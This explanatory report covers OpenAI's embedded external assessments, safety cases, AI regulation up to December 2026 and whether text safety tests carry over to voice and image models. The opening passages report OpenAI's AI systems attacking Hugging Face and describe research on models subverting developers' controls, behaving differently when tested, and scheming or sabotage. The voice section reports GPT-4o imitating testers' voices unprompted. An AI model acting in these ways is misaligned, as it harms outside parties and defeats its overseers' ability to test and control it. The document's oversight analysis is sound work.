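Calls for deeper access grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators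 "employee-like access". Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that later that month the company listed four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication.

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations whose staff would work with it. Their tasks differ a good deal:

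- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It sets its own priorities within the access it has.
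- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's task is the furthest from an independent assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, although he welcomes the extra help.

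Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff work at OpenAI on the company's devices and can read the models' unedited reasoning, a large number of transcripts and the documents behind safety cases. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace, but no payment. OpenAI approves each team member after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's wider programme includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

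Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. The committee receives the full version. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. The right to explain these limits is an improvement on a contract that lets the company approve everything, because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

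A more damaging restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet Apollo argued for embedding assessors partly on the grounds that some of the worst dangers arise before a company releases a model.

Critics also object to the limits on conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with them. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of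 work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

A dispute the month before makes these limits matter more. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it.

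OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), adopted in January, forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. Whether OpenAI followed it depends on what the three disclosed and what they had permission to disclose, and the public evidence does not settle either point. Under either account, an employee who notices something odd now has a reason to hesitate before telling an assessor, and the assessor is unlikely to find out what the employee held back. The three wrote that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety.

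### No one assigned to the voice

None of these assessments set out to examine voice, vision or image generation. The embedded assessments examine whether models work against their developers and whether the developers would notice. The tests that the Future of Life Institute listed for GPT-5 covered mainly biology, hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Microsoft's testers came closest, with "content safety" and "psychosocial harms", but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. METR and Apollo did not test GPT-4o's voice in their earlier work either. In July 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-Live, Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 covered deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

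METR and Apollo have reasons to focus on what AI models might do on their own. They specialise in it, and a model that sabotages its developer could cause far more harm than one that copies a voice. But the best arguments for independent assessment apply just as well to voice. So far, there is almost no evidence from voice products to support those arguments. External red teamers have tested such products under the developer's terms, and nobody yet knows whether an independent assessor would have found more.

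### The developers' reply

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI companies' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, states that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but does not replace it. Internal teams know their systems better, but outsiders can check whether the developer's tests measure what they should, try different methods or supply expertise that the company lacks.

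The testing of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss models is a good example of the first use. The company wanted to test how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that test, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its method instead. It changed the test in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

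The Forum's position does not address its main disagreement with Brundage and colleagues, who also say that audits should complement internal work. They disagree over who decides when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go. In the Forum's account, developers decide both according to what they judge useful. Casper and colleagues expect developers to use that freedom to limit access unless the law stops them.

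The practical objections are stronger. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, since weights and training data are valuable and a leak could help criminals. Casper and colleagues reply that an assessor could run tests on the developer's own computers without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites on comparable terms. Casper and colleagues also suspect that employees take more secrets to competitors than auditors would, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to control how assessors work than to keep them out.

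A few hundred thousand dollars for an external assessment is a small expense for a developer whose voice features reach 150 million people a week, but it could stop a small company from releasing an image generator. Repeating every internal test would cost far more, so the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. The Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments and that few experts know both AI testing and a particular danger. A good assessment of a voice model might need experts in telephone fraud, accents and attacks on neural networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire such specialists for parts of an audit and take responsibility for the whole. That would help, but a fraud expert has little reason to learn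 how to test voice models while the only customers are a few developers who can decide each time whether to commission an assessment.

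## The case for showing safety before release

Company testers and independent assessors both look for faults in a model, and the developer succeeds if nobody finds a serious one. Some researchers think the developer should instead have to show that the model is safe enough for a stated use, and should not release it until a reviewer accepts the argument.

Finding no serious problem may only mean that nobody looked hard. Suppose one company tests its voice model on 50 clips in an afternoon, while another spends three months testing with people who speak 45 languages between them. The first company is more likely to find nothing serious. If finding nothing is enough for release, the easiest way to qualify is to test badly. When the developer has to show that its model is safe, thin testing counts against it, because every gap in the evidence gives the reviewer a reason to refuse.

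### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Car makers and healthcare organisations now use them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying the method to advanced AI, quotes the standard definition, under which a safety case argues that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

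A safety case begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, and supports each with evidence, such as test results or design documents. The developer also states its assumptions, including the product version and conditions of use that the case covers. A reviewer then looks for the weakest step in the argument and can block the release. If the reviewer could only advise, the developer could release the model even if the argument were weak.

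*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three ways an AI developer could argue that a model is safe. The simplest is to argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. If the model has that ability, the developer can argue that safeguards will contain it or that the model will not use it. The first argument failed for voice copying in 2024, when GPT-4o imitated its testers' voices without being asked to. A safety case for a similar model has to rely mainly on safeguards to address that risk.

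### A short safety case for a voice assistant

Nobody can show that a voice assistant will never speak in a private person's voice, so the developer has to make a more precise claim, such as "When people use version 1 in our app with a preset voice, fewer than one conversation in 10 million will contain speech that a relative would mistake for a particular private person."

That figure is invented, and it is less strict than it looks. If 150 million people each had one conversation in a week, it would still allow up to 15 copied voices. Testing the claim directly would take tens of millions of conversations, with someone checking the audio of each, so the developer has to build the case for the claim in steps.

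| Step in the argument | Evidence it needs | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot give the assistant a voice to copy | Inspection of the app; attempts by testers to supply a sample | A later feature lets customers upload voices |
| The preset voices do not sound like any private person except the actors who agreed to provide them | Actors' contracts; listening tests | A voice happens to resemble someone the developer has never heard of |
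| The model leaves its preset voice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations | Long live conversations with varied speakers, noise, coughs, interruptions and requests for imitations | Testers use clean recordings, which rarely trigger the fault |
| A classifier stops at least 99 in 100 of these departures before the voice is recognisable | Several hundred real departures, covering every supported language | The classifier misses the closest imitations or reacts too late |
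| The classifier runs wherever the model runs | Live checks of every version of the app | An outage, or an update that disconnects the filter |

The third and fourth steps produce the number in the claim. One departure in 100,000 conversations, multiplied by one miss in 100 departures, gives one copied voice in 10 million conversations. This result holds only if the classifier performs that well on the departures this model produces, so a reviewer should reject results from a convenient set of fake voices. A perfect score on 50 real departures would not be enough either, since a classifier that missed 1 in 50 could easily get one by luck.

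The reviewer should also examine what the claim leaves out. This claim does not cover celebrities, and it assumes that nobody will record the assistant and alter its voice with other software. Those limits may be reasonable, but a developer could make a claim so narrow that it is easy to prove and of little use.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats a safety case as something to maintain throughout a system's life. In this example, the first step would become false once the company let customers upload voices. The company would then need a new argument about consent, even if the model had not changed.

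### Medicines and aircraft

Drug regulation is the best precedent for putting the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration, did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. She withheld approval and kept asking for more evidence because the firm had not adequately shown that the drug was safe. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries and very few in the United States. A rule that allowed sales until somebody found a serious problem would have let the firm sell the drug to Americans before the danger was known.

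A duty to show that an aircraft is safe protects passengers only if the reviewer is able and willing to reject the evidence. Before Boeing's 737 MAX entered service, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

AI models change more often than medicines, which weakens the comparison. A medicine usually keeps the same ingredients for decades. GPT-Live gained custom voices and then a successor within five months of its launch, so a full review of every version would be out of date before it ended. A partial solution is to approve specified kinds of change in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration already does for AI-based medical devices. Under a similar rule, a developer could improve a voice assistant's transcription without a new review but would need one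 before offering custom voices.

Regulators also approve a medicine for particular conditions, whereas a person might use a voice assistant for help with a crossword and then for advice about a bereavement. No developer could show convincingly that an assistant is safe for everything people might do with it. A case covering one hazard across all uses, like the one about copied voices, is much more realistic.

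The hardest difference to resolve is that no one has agreed how much harm from AI models is acceptable. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No such limit exists for copied voices, insulting guesses about a speaker or fake nudes, which may harm people who have never used the product. Until a public authority sets limits, a developer that writes a safety case also decides how much harm is acceptable.

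### Voice Engine

OpenAI came close to accepting this burden of proof with Voice Engine, a model that needs only text and a 15-second recording to imitate a speaker. The company built it in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's preset voices. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), OpenAI announced that it would preview voice cloning with a few partners but not release it widely. The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

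OpenAI also said that any wide release of such technology should have two safeguards. One was a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice. The other was a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people, so only the first would protect a private person.

Doctors in the preview had used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour, working from a video she had made for a school project. Because OpenAI held the model back, most people in her position could not use it. Fraudsters could still clone voices, because other companies were already selling the technology. OpenAI acknowledged this by urging banks to stop using voices to identify customers, whether or not it released the model.

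OpenAI has since relaxed the restriction in stages. In June 2024, its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* described the model as "not widely available yet" and confirmed that GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI's new speech models for developers still could not clone voices, but that the company planned to allow custom ones. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, though still only for customers OpenAI considers eligible.

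OpenAI now checks for consent. According to its developer instructions, the speaker must record a set consent sentence in one of 16 languages, and the cloning sample must come from the same person. The system rejects a mismatch, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. The instructions do not mention a no-go list, although OpenAI may have one.

A reviewer would probably ask about the consent sentence first. It is fixed and public, so someone could use another company's cloning software to generate a recording of a stranger reading it. The fake consent recording would then match the fake voice sample. Screening customers makes this attack less likely, but a safety case would need results from testers who had tried it.

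OpenAI also lets any customer of its developer service create a voice from a written description, including accent, age and pitch, without a consent recording. It forbids requests to imitate a named person and warns that the voices may not be unique. Someone could still describe a neighbour's voice without naming her. The likeness would probably be much cruder than a clone, but only listening tests could show by how much.

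Voice Engine shows that a developer can hold back one risky ability and still release useful products. But OpenAI set the conditions for wider release and decided when it had met them. No outside reviewer could have stopped the release.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that review can delay benefits like the one to the patient who recovered her voice. The objection is strongest against a single long review of everything a model can do. Reviewing only the features that create a serious new hazard would be quicker, and the rest of the product could be released in the meantime.

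A second worry is that requiring proof of safety would entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers, testers and a few months without revenue from a new model. Secret rules add to their advantage. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Publishing the requirements and matching them to a product's reach would reduce this advantage, though a small firm would still find it expensive to collect several hundred recordings of copied voices.

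The most serious objection is that a safety case is no more reliable than the tests beneath it. The voice assistant's case has five steps. If each were 95 percent likely to hold, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77 percent of the time. A polished document can make that doubt easy to miss. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and had missed the dangers they were supposed to find.

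*Safety cases for frontier AI* reasonably replies that writing out the argument is a good way to test it. If a developer has measured its classifier only on synthetic voices, that weak step is easier to see in a safety case than in a list of scores. This helps only if the reviewer is looking for weak steps, so the Nimrod inquiry is a better argument for having a strong reviewer than for rejecting safety cases.

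### How far the law had gone by December 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose multimodal model. The main rules are the EU's AI Act, laws in three American states and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. They differ a good deal in how much they call for before release.

| Measure | Must testing come before release? | Who does it? | What does the public see? | Does it cover voice and image harms? |
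|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, for the most advanced models | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Summaries where necessary; the regulator gets the full report | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish its risk assessment by the time of release | The developer; outsiders are optional | The safety framework and a report on each new model | No, only catastrophic risks |
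| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | The developer | The safety framework | No, only catastrophic risks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much as in California; the audits are annual and not tied to releases | The developer, with an independent auditor from 2028 | The safety framework | No, only catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | No | An internal team and an external auditor | A timetable for safety controls, but not necessarily the audit | The accord does not name them |

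#### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could spread widely through society. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test their models.

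That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) resembles a safety case in some ways. Before releasing a model, a company that signs it must have a safety framework and assess the model. The company must also give the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, but it can release the model without waiting for the office to agree.

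The code also requires independent external evaluation, with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. A speaking model might meet the first exemption on the strength of text tests, because similarity depends partly on benchmark scores. The second could apply because few evaluators know how to test speech. Evaluators who do take part are promised "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

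The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*; Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Developers can still launch a model without the Commission's approval. The AI Office began by sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

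European law goes further than the American measures on voice and images. Since 2 August, companies have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a machine, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Synthetic images, video and audio must also carry marks that software can read, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to add them. GPT-Live's watermark arrived two days before the rules took effect, which suggests that a legal deadline can lead companies to add safeguards sooner.

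Labels tell people what they are hearing, but they do not show that a model won't copy a voice. The code's main safety tests deal with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It also asks developers to consider wider risks, including sexual images made without consent, but lets developers judge which risks are systemic. A tool that someone uses to imitate a neighbour's voice would probably not count as a systemic risk unless the problem became widespread. Gao reports that a separate ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material or non-consensual sexual content was due to take effect on 2 December. Laws on testing for such material, and regulators' action over the chatbot Grok, address image generators more directly.

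#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part, though the law does not require them to involve any.

The developer must list the kinds of output the model produces, so the public will learn whether it can produce speech. But the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a scam that uses a cloned voice to take a couple's savings falls far below the threshold.

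New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much closer to a duty to show safety. The final law relies on disclosure instead. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

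Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Under this requirement, developers can no longer choose each time whether to hire an assessor. But because the audits are annual, a company could release a voice model and replace it before the next audit.

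#### Washington

The federal government relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House finished in August covers models' hacking abilities. The administration has since declined to release key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework also covers speech or images.

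On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of oversight the accord calls for: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats as areas to monitor. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

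The companies later agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They also don't have to finish before a company releases its next model.

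Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company with no control for copied voices could still get a favourable report.

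## Do safety tests written for text hold for speech and images?

Many of the tests that company testers, outside auditors and regulators use for harmful requests began as lists of typed prompts. Reusing them makes sense because the lists took years to build, and a model that refuses to explain credit card fraud in writing should also refuse when someone asks aloud, as it usually does. There is much less evidence about dangers that come from how something sounds or what a picture shows, because the old lists contained no such cases to convert.

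### Reading the old tests aloud

For GPT-4o, OpenAI used Voice Engine to convert the prompts from its text tests to speech. OpenAI then played the recordings to the model and gave a transcript of each spoken reply to the automatic grader it already used for typed answers.

| Share of replies | Typed prompts | Spoken prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not a needless refusal | 0.81 | 0.82 |

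OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's refusals transferred strongly from text to audio, and the average scores support that. GPT-4o refused harmless requests about as often in speech as in text, so greater caution in speech does not explain its safety score there.

The averages are less informative about individual requests. Suppose the test had 1,000 prompts. The model would then have answered 50 unsafely in text and 70 in speech. If all 50 were among the 70, switching to speech made only 20 more requests unsafe. If the two groups did not overlap, it made 70 requests unsafe and 50 others safe. The published scores are consistent with either case. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can also try both text and speech, and would get one for between 70 and 120 of the requests. A product that accepts both may therefore be less safe than either score suggests. Publishing the result for each prompt,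 or just the number of results that changed, would show how much the two groups overlap.

### What a synthetic voice leaves out

Equations and computer code are hard to read aloud, so when a model fails on a spoken version of them, the speech synthesiser may have caused the failure. OpenAI avoided or rewrote such prompts because it thought people were unlikely to dictate them to a voice assistant.

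A bigger problem is that synthetic speech is clearer than that of real callers, who may mumble, cry or sit next to a television. OpenAI acknowledged that intonation, emotional tone, background noise and other people talking could change the model's behaviour in ways this kind of test would miss. It also had anecdotal evidence that noise and interruptions made GPT-4o less safe. The 0.93 is therefore best read as a score for clear speech without background noise.

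OpenAI tested accents separately, using the 27 English voices mentioned earlier. Voice Engine generated that speech too, from samples of real speakers. On four standard tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with those voices than with three of OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference was not significant. This is reassuring about English accents, but less so about how GPT-4o would handle real callers, because scripted speech in a synthetic Nigerian accent lacks the false starts and local expressions of a Nigerian caller.

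The grader, like any program that reads only transcripts, also misses a menacing tone or a sound effect in the answer.

Even where refusals transfer, other abilities may not. GPT-4o beat its predecessor on 21 of the 22 written tests of medical knowledge that OpenAI gave it. On one set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam, the score rose from 78.2 to 89.4 percent. OpenAI said more work was needed to learn whether these results would hold in audio. A model can refuse a request if it gets only the gist, but to give safe advice about a medicine it has to hear the name correctly. Hydroxyzine (for allergies), for example, sounds a lot like hydralazine (for high blood pressure).

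Tests of child safety have a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how the company's flagship model treats users under 18, in areas such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas. But OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, which means the system had already classed the user as young. On a tablet that a family shares, the child's voice may be the only clue to the user's age, and Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to act on it. OpenAI's red teamers tried childlike voices on GPT-Live, but the company published no score for those tests.

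### Two test sets for GPT-Live

By July 2026 OpenAI had built new tests for voice. It used two sets of prompts to compare the GPT-Live models with those behind its previous product, Advanced Voice Mode. The scores below are for the larger models, which paying users get. Each score is the share of responses that the grader judged safe.

| Hazard | Real recordings: old model | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: old model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
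|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI drew the first set from voice chats that users had shared and removed personal details. It says it then transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and graded it. This description leaves unclear whether the model was given the recording or the transcript. OpenAI calls the tests "voice-native", so the transcript was probably for the grader. If the model was given the transcript instead, the test would capture how people phrase things in conversation but not how they sound.

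For the second set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, focusing on rare cases and the boundaries of the rules, and converted them to speech. It used the same method in 2024, but with easier questions. The method can cover situations that rarely appear in shared recordings, but it still has the weakness that the speech is synthetic.

GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on the synthetic set, but 16 of every 100 of its responses on mental health were still unsafe. For GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model that free users get by default, the number fell from 53 to 19. On real recordings about mental health, the larger model did not improve, while the smaller model's score rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

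The two sets gave different results for emotional reliance. The larger model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real recordings, meaning that unsafe responses to the recordings rose from 12 to 18 in 100. The smaller model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.89 on the synthetic prompts and stayed at 0.78 on the recordings.

OpenAI sensibly attributes such differences to the clear, deliberately constructed risks in the synthetic prompts. It says real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, some users keep pressing the model, and failures on the recordings can be subtler and less severe. In its view, a high synthetic score shows that safety training is transferring for clear risks but "may not translate to production behavior". This warning is useful for any test written in advance, whether spoken or typed. A lonely person seldom says they are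 becoming dependent on a chatbot. They might mention during a half-hour conversation that they have cancelled dinner with a friend, whereas a prompt written from a policy is likely to be more direct.

OpenAI reports that the fall on emotional reliance was not statistically significant. Significance depends heavily on the number of recordings, which OpenAI does not give in the card. By a rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent, a fall of that size would become significant at about 270 recordings per model, so OpenAI probably used fewer. With 200 recordings, the result would be compatible with anything from a 1-point improvement to a 13-point fall. The test was too small to show whether the model got worse, and a 13-point fall would be serious in a product used by millions of people.

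### Why the new model starts ahead

Hard cases are worth testing, but OpenAI chose the real recordings from the old models' weak spots, which lowers the old model's score automatically.

A safety test built from one model's failures can make an equally safe model look much safer. If an old model and a new one each respond badly in 300 of the same 10,000 conversations, and 100 of those conversations are the same for both, they are equally safe overall. But the old model scores zero on a test built from its own 300 failures, while the new one scores 0.67 because it fails only the 100 they share. A test built from the new model's failures would reverse the result.

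The real effect is milder because a response can be less than ideal without being unsafe, and a model may respond better when given the same prompt again. Both help explain how the old model could score 0.96 on personal data in a set built around its weaknesses. The bias should also be smaller in the synthetic set, for which OpenAI chose areas where it expected existing models to do poorly.

This makes GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance more worrying. The test was built from another model's mistakes, which favoured GPT-Live-1, yet GPT-Live-1 still scored lower than that model. The bias in the test can't explain the lower score, though chance might.

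For the other hazards, GPT-Live-1's own score is more trustworthy than its lead over the old model. On synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour that were designed to be difficult, 3 of 100 responses were unsafe, which is a good result whatever the old model scored. But we can't work out from the published figures how much of the rise from the old model's 0.63 came from better training. A fairer comparison would add a random sample of conversations, or hard cases that people had picked without seeing either model's response.

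Comparisons with 2024 are even less reliable. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on spoken prompts that year, and in 2026 its successor in Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.63 on synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour. The later questions were harder and covered a single hazard, so the lower score does not show that the voice mode had become more dangerous. For the same reason, GPT-Live's 0.97 does not show a 4-point improvement on GPT-4o. In its Astra card, OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test questions change.

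### Safety borrowed from a second model

OpenAI also relied on transfer between models. It reasons that when GPT-Live hands a task to its background model, the work benefits from that model's safety training. It describes GPT-Live as inheriting the underlying model's safeguards for biological and chemical risks. It judged that the voice models could not plausibly reach its "High" level of danger on their own in any tracked category. It did not run its AI self-improvement tests on them because they were less capable than the existing GPT-5.5 Thinking.

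This is reasonable as long as the background model receives enough of the conversation to detect a dangerous request. But the voice model decides when to hand work over. A caller might complain about an ex-wife for ten minutes and then ask for help finding an address, which could look harmless if the background model received only that last request. Testing the two models together, as OpenAI did, is the right way to find such failures.

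GPT-Live-1.1, which ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers have had since 15 October, weakens the argument from borrowed safety. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), developers can connect it to a background model of their own choice. If a travel company connects a cheap model with poor safety training, callers will still hear OpenAI's voice model, but without the safeguards of OpenAI's background models. OpenAI's tests with its own background models would then have covered a different product from the one callers use.

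The new version also recognises letters and numbers more reliably, which should make conversations about doses and account numbers safer. It follows instructions better, which should help a business keep the assistant to its rules but might also make it more likely to obey a second voice in the room. Only new tests could show which effect is larger. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the July scores should not be applied to the new version.

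### From GPT-4V to Astra

OpenAI faced the same question about images earlier. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) accompanied the broad release of a version of GPT-4 that could analyse pictures. Galileo, a company that sells AI testing tools, reports in its article *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers* that the model refused 97.2 percent of requests for illicit instructions. The model also refused every request in the test to infer something that an image did not support.

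The second test covered a hazard that exists only because the model can process images of people, which makes it a better precedent for testing voice than a list of old text prompts read aloud. But a perfect score for correct refusals does not show how often the model also refuses reasonable requests. GPT-4V was already describing the world to blind and partially sighted people through the app Be My Eyes, which Galileo says had more than half a million users. These users need answers to questions such as whether the man at the door is wearing a uniform.

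OpenAI's later tests combine words and pictures in one request. For example, someone might send a photograph of a homemade weapon and type "How do I build this?" The typed question is harmless by itself, and the photograph might be fine in a news article, so a test that covers each separately could miss the danger. OpenAI introduced these tests with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its assistant that can operate a computer. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects test results, gives scores for four older models on what appear to be the same tests.

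| Hazard | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5, main | GPT-5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

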